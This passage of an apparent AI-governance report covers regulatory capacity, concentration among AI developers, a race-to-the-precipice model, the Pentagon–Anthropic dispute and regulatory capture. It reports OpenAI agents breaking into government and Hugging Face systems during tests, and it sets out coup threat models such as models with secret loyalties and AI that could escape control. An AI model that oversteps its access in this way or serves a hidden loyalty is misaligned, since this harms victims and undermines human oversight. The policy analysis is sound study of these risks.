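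Legal authority was much of what Australia lacked. The government is only now considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support such a duty, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A reporting duty might have removed most of the 29-day delay, but OpenAI could not have reported a breach before noticing it. To notice breaches, a developer has to monitor its agents while they work. OpenAI now does this, and it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company made this change after a public scandal, which suggests that concern for reputation can partly substitute for regulation, but only once the public has found out.

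A public body could not do all the detection itself. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for further incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips, Information Age reported. At $500,000 a day, the American testing centre's annual budget of $10 million would last 20 days. A regulator could more realistically require developers to search, check a sample of the results and punish concealment. This needs fewer staff but leaves the regulator dependent on what companies tell it. Outsiders provide some check. The Straits Times noted that OpenAI acknowledged certain incidents only after others had reported them publicly.

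These cases are probably not typical of all incidents, because only discovered breaches can be dated. They were also fairly mild. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records in Australia, and Hugging Face had contained its intruder before OpenAI noticed anything. A three-month delay was tolerable for a breach of a statistics site, but it might be far too long for an agent that was copying itself to other servers.

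### From detection to decision

News of a danger also has to reach people who understand it. Services Australia rated the breach as low impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute, which might have assessed the breach's wider significance, was among the last to hear. According to Information Age, an aide to the minister raised the subject by text message, partly because people would ask when the institute had been told. The agency's technical staff acted quickly once they opened the email, but they treated the breach as a website fault and so had less reason to ask why an AI agent had attacked the site.

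The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. A government that has just lost data has its own reasons to keep the breach secret, even though an early announcement might prompt other organisations to check their systems.

Better technology does not fix weak institutions by itself. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. The model found fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

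### Could private bodies do the job?

Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, thought a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. He proposed that the government license several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary. If a developer met a certifier's heightened standard of care, the law would protect it from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and the government would oversee them to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

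The proposal has strengths. Certifiers could pay higher salaries than a civil service can, and if one of them used a poor method, the others could show a better one. Ball also wanted them to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. A certifier doing this might have noticed in the spring of 2026 that OpenAI was not watching its agents closely enough.

But the reward for joining, protection from lawsuits over misuse, would have given OpenAI little reason to prevent the 2026 incidents. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own tests. No customer had misused them, so the protection would not have affected the company's liability for either break-in.

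Ordinary liability is weak for a different reason. A victim can sue only if it knows about the injury, and Services Australia did not. Even if it had known, the damages for some non-sensitive statistics might have been small, although the incident was an important warning. Courts compensate for harm that has already happened, whereas oversight is meant to act on near misses. A developer also cannot pay more than it is worth, which limits how much the threat of a lawsuit can deter a disaster that costs more than that, as in the example of the $20 million test.

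The certifiers in Ball's scheme, like the private auditors that Stein and colleagues proposed, would still need skilled public supervision, which a weak government might fail to provide. The scheme is best seen as a way to get more oversight from scarce public expertise.

### What happens when supervisors disappear

Older industries offer better evidence about enforcement than AI does. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied American savings and loan associations, banks that lent mainly for homes. In September 1983, the regional body that supervised almost 500 of them moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The condition of the banks did not prompt the move, which Texas had sought since the 1950s and got after Arkansas lost influence in Congress. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate. Only two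 of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had to cover 550,000 square miles between them. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

Because the legal rules stayed the same throughout, this is a test of capacity rather than authority. Kandrac and Schlusche measured how much each bank's risky property investments changed after the move, then subtracted the change at similar banks in other districts. Before the move, these investments had followed parallel trends in the two groups.

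With less supervision, the banks moved into riskier business. As a share of assets, their risky property investments rose by an average of about 3.5 percentage points more than at savings banks elsewhere, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The banks' capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets, so modest losses on the extra investments could bankrupt them. They also grew 15% to 21% more than other savings banks. The extra risk stopped growing in early 1986, when 250 supervisors and examiners arrived from other districts for six weeks of intensive checks.

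The central result is convincing. The same pattern appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri. Neither state relied much on oil, which counts against the Texas oil and property boom as an alternative explanation. Commercial banks in the affected district had a different supervisor and did not take on extra risk. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the journal version, reached the same conclusions.

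The estimated cost is less certain. The 2018 draft attributed about 24 extra bank failures and $5.4 billion of losses to the missing supervisors, using a calculation it called naive. The calculation combined the extra risk in the district with the usual link between such risk and bank failure elsewhere.

A supervisor's distance from a bank also seems to affect how much risk the bank takes. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) describes a study which found that banks relied more on borrowed money after regulators closed local field offices, especially where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor. The proposed explanation is that nearby supervisors pick up information that does not appear in financial statements. An AI regulator that sees only the documents a developer sends it might miss similar information.

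The owners of the savings banks, like frontier AI developers, could take risks that fell partly on other people, because a government insurance fund paid for much of the damage when the banks failed. The differences are also large. Nobody can test whether an AI system will escape control as reliably as bank supervisors could recognize a bad loan. The savings banks also lost a working system of supervision, which AI developers have never had. The study is good evidence that companies take more risks when nobody is checking, but it cannot show how much safer AI would be with 100 more evaluators.

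### What inspections achieve

Workplace safety provides a better experiment because California chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Random choice matters because many inspections follow an accident or a safety complaint, and injuries tend to fall after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector comes.

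Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years. He and his colleagues used insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous even as it becomes safer. Similarly, if a new regulator makes AI developers report more incidents, the count could rise at first even if their systems are improving.

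A larger federal study found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces that the government had entered in a lottery for inspections between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that each inspection cut serious injuries by about 4% over four years on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That estimate is probably too low, because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces the lottery had not selected. The published analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), put the reduction at 9% over five years. It also found that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

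A 4% to 9% reduction in injuries is worthwhile when injuries are common and an inspection costs about $3,400. The same reduction in the risk of a single catastrophe would help much less. If the chance of an AI disaster were 10%, a 9% reduction would only lower it to 9.1%. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since an AI regulator could check a developer continually and perhaps stop a release, and the California study did not measure how much the threat of inspection makes other firms more careful. But many hazards of general AI are unfamiliar, unlike the unguarded machines and other known hazards that a safety inspector looks for.

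### The cost of mistakes

Regulators also make mistakes, and some of the worst are hard to see. If officials delay a model that would have sped up medical research, the patients who die in the meantime will never know that the delay was a cause. Officials who approve a dangerous system can expect public blame, so they have a reason to be too cautious. Rules can also cover the wrong models or companies. Ball observed that several legal thresholds for frontier models did not cover the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although those models were clearly at the frontier. As AI improves, a fixed threshold may apply to small firms that cannot afford to comply.

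The available measurements are mildly reassuring. The California inspections caused no detectable loss of jobs or sales, and 4.4% of inspected firms closed during the study, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* that banks which received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans without growing more slowly or earning less. But none of this research counted useful products that were never made, so it supports inspections and testing much better than it supports a power to ban new models.

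An official who lacks the expertise to judge an AI model is more likely to block a safe one or approve a dangerous one. A government that gives a regulator strong powers before hiring people who understand AI could therefore make things worse. This risk is a reason to build expertise and enforcement together, but only a weak reason to leave developers unsupervised.

### Countries that import AI

Most countries, including nearly all poorer ones, use AI that foreign companies develop. Their regulators cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, and threatening to exclude a developer from a small market would put little pressure on it. Even much stronger institutions would mainly change how much harm these countries suffer. They would do little to make the development of general AI safer, because the important decisions are made elsewhere.

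Australia's experience suggests how exposed countries with weak institutions are. Australia is rich and has a signals intelligence agency, a round-the-clock security centre and its own AI Safety Institute, yet it learned of the Medicare breach from an email that lay unread for a day and a half. A poorer government might have no public inbox to receive such a warning, or nobody to confirm it. It might also struggle to get a senior executive to travel there and apologise to its parliament.

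Some remedies are inexpensive, such as a government giving developers an emergency contact or neighbouring countries sharing a team that investigates breaches. A United States law requiring developers to notify foreign victims promptly would probably help countries that import AI more than most laws those countries could pass themselves. Richer countries also have a selfish reason to help. As dangerous capabilities become cheaper, a criminal group could use them from wherever the police are least able to stop it, against victims in any country.

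## Concentration among AI developers and its effect on risk

Most countries import AI because very few firms can build the most capable models. Concentrated technology power means that a few firms control the computing power, capital, talent and models that AI development depends on. Some of these are much more concentrated than others.

### What a few firms control

Concentration is easiest to measure in computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a breakdown by manufacturer, Epoch AI found that Google had the most, mainly because it designs its own chips. These figures are approximate because the data don't cover every owner and Epoch AI rates each chip by its peak speed.

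The companies that build frontier models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for computing power. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put their combined use at only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Adding xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still gives less than half. Much of the rest runs other software, such as the systems that choose adverts and videos.

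This share could rise quickly. Suppose the two leaders start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI offered a similar calculation as a naive illustration. Investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it probably cannot keep growing fast enough to sustain this pace unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

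Capital is a barrier to newcomers. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple the previous year's figure. Even rich developers rely on competitors for computing power. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one whole data centre and part of another, and it also rents chips from Google.

Nobody has a comparable measure for talent, but the competition to hire AI researchers suggests that developers consider a small number of them very valuable. Mark Zuckerberg offered some of them very large pay packages. Staff can also have power over their employer. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days.

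AI models are less concentrated than the resources needed to make them. Epoch AI judged that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind the leading models in quality.

### Structural and instrumental power

Instrumental power is influence a firm gains by deliberate action, such as lobbying, donations and hiring. Structural power is influence a firm has without acting, because governments depend on its investment, services or knowledge. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials need jobs and growth to stay in office but cannot order companies to invest, so they try to anticipate what business wants. A minister might drop an AI safety rule because she expects a developer would otherwise build its next data centre elsewhere, even if nobody from the company has contacted her.

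Structural power is hard to observe because it leaves no record of meetings or payments. A firm that never lobbies may have no influence, or it may have so much that it does not need to lobby. One way to tell which is to look at cases where a government and a firm want opposite things, such as the dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic described at the end of this section.

Concentration could also change the risk if no firm had any influence over policy at all, because it affects how developers treat one another.

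### A race with two teams and with five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

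The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by cutting a few precautions.

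Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same *s* and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
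- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or total safety (*s* = 1) if that number is above 1. With *e* = 1 and µ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 1/5 and face an 80% chance. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous, while the benefit of cutting safety stays the same.

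Disaster is more likely when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. If each of *n* teams knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], as long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1. When µ and *e* are both 1, this gives 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With the same values of µ and *e*, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the chances of disaster are again 67% and 83%.

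The table applies the formulas to other values of *e* and µ. Each cell gives the chance of disaster first for two teams, then for five.

| Enmity and importance of capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0%, 60% | 56%, 72% | 42%, 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 4 | 0%, 0% | 4.7%, 4.0% | 12%, 27% |

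Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, but other changes can lower it more. When teams know everyone's capability, with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. Keeping five teams but raising µ to 4, so that capability matters more, lowers it to 27%. More teams can be slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

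Real developers can compare their AI systems on public rankings, so the right-hand column is probably closest to their situation. In the model, a regulator that published every developer's progress could make the race more dangerous, which is an argument for giving some test results only to officials. But the model covers only knowledge of capability, and evidence that a rival is taking careful precautions might reassure the other developers.

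The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the right values of *e* and µ. In the model, the only downside of precautions is that they make a team more likely to lose the race, so a team without rivals would always choose total safety. A real monopolist might still skip an expensive test because it would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a disaster. The model also leaves out inspectors and safety research shared between teams. It does suggest that fewer competitors would probably reduce race pressure if everything else stayed the same.

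### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

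This closely resembles the leader's behaviour in the model when everyone's capability is public, where it takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. It is good evidence that race pressure persists with only about five leading American developers, especially since Anthropic talks about safety more than most. It is weaker evidence about the effect of concentration, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done with 20 close rivals, or with one. A company might also blame competitors for a decision it wanted to make for commercial reasons.

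The new condition gives concentration some value. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer far ahead of everyone else would still have a reason to pause, while five developers with similar models could each cite the other four as a reason not to.

### Watching a few firms, and letting them agree

An industry with fewer developers takes fewer evaluators to oversee. Stein and colleagues' survey implied that roughly 33 to 333 evaluators would be needed for ten major models a year, the number five developers would produce if each released two. If 50 developers each released two, an overseer would need ten times as many evaluators.

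As long as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, a regulator could also require a few cloud companies to report very large training runs, and compare these reports with what the developers say. This check would weaken if developers bought their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly interested in doing so, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

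An agreement to slow down, which several chief executives called for in 2026, is also easier among a few firms, because each has to believe that the others are complying. Five firms form 10 pairs that need to trust each other, and 50 firms form 1,225. However, Chinese developers would have to join or fall far enough behind for the others to ignore them.

Competition law limits what the firms can agree to do. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like a cartel restricting output. Claiming that the agreement protects the public is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law does not let firms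 defend such agreements by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

Much safety cooperation is probably still lawful. Developers can usually share information about security flaws, fund joint research and write common testing standards, as long as they do not use this cooperation to coordinate prices or launch dates. Each can also decide on its own to pause, and they can jointly ask the government for a law that slows everyone down. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, also gives companies a defence against competition claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved.

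EU law is a little more flexible. Firms can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A joint pause might meet these conditions, but the firms would have to prove it and could face large fines if they failed.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. Competition authorities exist partly to stop large rivals from merging, so a government that wanted fewer AI developers for safety reasons would have to decide whether safety or competition matters more.

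### Decisions by a few executives

A few executives decide which models to release, how long to test them and what the models should refuse to do. Voters cannot remove these executives, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI after its board fired him in 2023 suggests that a board may not be able to either.

Splitting the industry into more companies would not make any executive more accountable, and it might make a reckless decision more likely. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of releasing something very dangerous in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 23% with five developers and 92% with 50. The main objection to concentration is therefore about the consequences when one of a few powerful companies makes a mistake or acts in bad faith.

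When many customers depend on one supplier, a single mistake can affect all of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. If most banks and power companies relied on two or three AI models, a hidden flaw in one of them could affect a large part of the economy at once. Criminals would also have a strong reason to steal one of those models, although it is easier to guard a few models well than to guard hundreds.

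Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but users can usually strip out their safety measures after downloading them, as Aguirre pointed out in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. A developer that hosts its own model can correct it for every customer, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model. Aguirre also doubted that open models would spread power much, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He preferred to keep powerful systems under tight control and spread the benefits, for example through public or non-profit developers, or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies.

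### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country, even an established democracy, because the group would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. They described three ways this might happen.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. These systems would follow orders to arrest the opposition or ignore a court unless their designers had trained them to refuse illegal orders.

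Someone at a developer could give an AI a secret loyalty to themselves. The model would behave normally in tests, and armies and ministries would start to use it, but it would later serve that person. If developers used the model to build its successors, those models could have the same loyalty.

A few people could also have exclusive access to a model far more capable than any available to the public. They could run a very large number of copies to plan strategy, break into computer networks and design weapons, while any potential opponents had weaker tools.

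Concentration matters most for the risk that one group has exclusive access to advanced AI. If several developers were at a similar level, a group inside one of them would face rivals with comparable AI, and other laboratories could help look for secret loyalties. In the race model, fewer teams means less risk, but preventing exclusive access requires at least a few, with none far ahead. Hundreds are unnecessary, since a rough balance among five is enough to prevent a monopoly.

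No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument depends on guesses about what future AI will do. Developers also cannot yet guarantee that AI systems would be as obedient as a plotter would need. This is only partly reassuring, because a plotter who overestimated his control would give an unreliable system power over an army.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers and governments adopt rules against such uses, check models for secret loyalties and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. Most of these measures are easier to put in place before anyone has a large lead.

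### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and a frontier developer clashed openly, and court records contain unusually good evidence about who had power over whom. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

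On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. He gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

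Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks, and said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

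The two rulings can be partly reconciled. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court accepted that the first law requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but read the second law as not requiring one. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, although the appeals ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. The dissenting judge thought both laws required a bad motive.

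Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

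The government had the power to hurt Anthropic. The company told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Competition among developers strengthened the government's position, because Hegseth could threaten to buy from someone else. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, he would have had to rely on compulsion or do without the technology.

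But the government did not get what it asked for, as Anthropic kept both restrictions. The company could afford to lose the agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. That is about 0.3% of its annualised revenue, which Epoch AI put at $30 billion by the end of March. The department also still wanted Claude. It required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and just after the ban it was still negotiating and told the company "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Anthropic's power here was structural, because the government kept coming back for technology it found useful.

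So the state had more power than a single supplier, but not enough to make it obey. This is weak evidence about whether the state can oversee AI. In Mann's terms, the ban was an exercise of despotic power and took little more than a few public announcements, whereas judging whether Claude is safe enough to guide a weapon takes infrastructural power. The government's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

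The dispute also suggests that a developer can do little to stop a government that wants to misuse AI. Anthropic restricted military use only by contract. It could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits technically, and the department could turn to a rival with fewer objections. Employees at rival developers may be a better check than the companies themselves. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and a developer that needs its best researchers cannot easily ignore their refusal to build something.

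## How AI companies influence policy, and when influence becomes capture

Anthropic and the Defense Department fought in open court, which is unusual. Companies more often try to influence a government before it makes a decision, through meetings, advice and donations. Officials need some of this contact, because they would write poor rules for AI if they never spoke to its developers. Influence becomes regulatory capture when it shifts the rules, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and toward the industry's.

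### A test for capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by getting the state to require licenses that keep out newcomers. Later economists widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006), quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), described capture as the process through which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition is broad enough to include a company persuading a regulator to correct an arithmetical error.

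Carpenter and Moss (2013) were stricter. In their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show three things:

1. There is a public interest, stated clearly enough that somebody could argue against it.
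2. Policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. The industry deliberately worked for the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Without a stated public interest, "capture" just means a policy the speaker dislikes. ProMarket pointed out that inefficient rules do not by themselves amount to capture, since legislators can write bad rules without industry influence. A claim of capture also has to show that the industry caused the change. Otherwise, a government that always wanted light rules will look captured whenever companies are pleased with it.

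Capture also comes in degrees, as Moss and Carpenter stressed in the conclusion to the same book. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all. In weak capture, the rules still do some good, but less than they would have without the industry's influence. Carpenter called it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens regulation instead of using it against competitors. Most complaints about AI companies allege this kind of capture, which is hard to prove because it requires comparing the actual law with one that might have passed.

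It is also hard to agree on what the public interest in AI is. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, far more than any other goal. That goal gives a usable standard for the dangers of general AI: a change in the rules is bad for the public if it makes outsiders less likely to detect a danger and act on it, without bringing a comparable benefit.

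### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues carried out their interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans from government, universities and think tanks. They counted how many interviews described each channel as important in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
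| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

Agenda-setting means steering which problems officials discuss and how they think about them. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. They also proposed regulating particular uses of AI, which would put the duties on their customers, instead of regulating general-purpose models. Some published their own safety policies, which several experts expected to become the template for law. That is roughly what happened in California, which now requires large developers to write and follow such a policy. This kind of influence is hard to judge, because Anthropic's published policy gave legislators a workable idea but may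 also have made stricter ideas seem unnecessary.

Lobbying is easier to measure. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels, companies accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) put federal lobbying by eight of the largest technology firms at $71 million in 2025, though that figure includes lobbying on other subjects, such as tax. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A trade association can oppose it on their behalf, and one expert thought that an apparent industry consensus was the biggest influence, because governments tend to defer to it.

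Companies also supply expertise. Officials who know they lack technical knowledge ask the people who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* argued that those people usually have a stake in the outcome. A company can describe its model's benefits in detail and say little about its training data. It can also draw officials into technical arguments they are bound to lose. A former congressional staffer compared this to disputing a military strategy using only the military's statistics. Academics could offer a second opinion, but many depend on AI companies for grants or computing power.

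Weak institutions and corporate influence reinforce each other most directly through this channel. A public body without its own evaluators cannot check what a developer tells it, so it has to take the developer's word or guess. Spending on evaluators therefore reduces both the risk of capture and the risk of missing a danger. It would do much less to reduce firms' structural power, which does not depend on any of these channels.

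AI companies and governments hire from each other. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for changes to the EU AI Act that would help the company. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, moved to Microsoft. Companies have also paid for technical advisers to work in congressional offices. The experts disagreed about how much this mattered in 2024, but several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. An official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to treat it leniently. But banning such moves would make it hard for a testing centre to find anyone who had built a frontier model.

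Only four interviews described donations as important. That result is out of date, since the large AI campaign funds did not exist until 2025.

### What interviews and news articles can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. Experts in the group had collected 25 of the articles. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two readers coded each article and settled their differences by discussion.

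The articles contained 249 instances, and all but 11 articles had at least one. The most common justification for the companies' conduct was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15%. The two most common mechanisms outside public messaging were disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them.

The choice of articles made a large difference to the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts picked but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The movement of officials between government and industry appeared in 24% of the experts' selection and 5% of the Reuters stories. The experts had picked articles about the subject, so the higher figures are a poor guide to how common lobbying is. The lower figures are no better, because lobbying mostly happens in private and a news agency reports only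 what it learns. The coding was also difficult. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35.

More basically, many of the 27 mechanisms are not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A developer that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but it has not changed the law or its enforcement. Exaggerating a product's abilities or sponsoring a conference may not affect policy. Birhane and colleagues said they were not measuring how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency needs other support. Investigators can still use the list to check what a company has tried.

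The interviews are also limited because Wei and colleagues chose their experts partly through personal contacts and invited nobody who worked at a company developing general-purpose models. The count of 15 out of 17 shows that informed outsiders saw agenda-setting as widespread, but not that it changed a law. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured.

Neither study compares what governments did with what they would have done without the companies. Individual laws allow a partial comparison, because there are often versions of the text from before and after the industry's campaign.

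### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to include a way to shut them down and to hire an outside auditor every year. Wiener weakened the bill before it passed. Partly at Anthropic's suggestion, he dropped a planned new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

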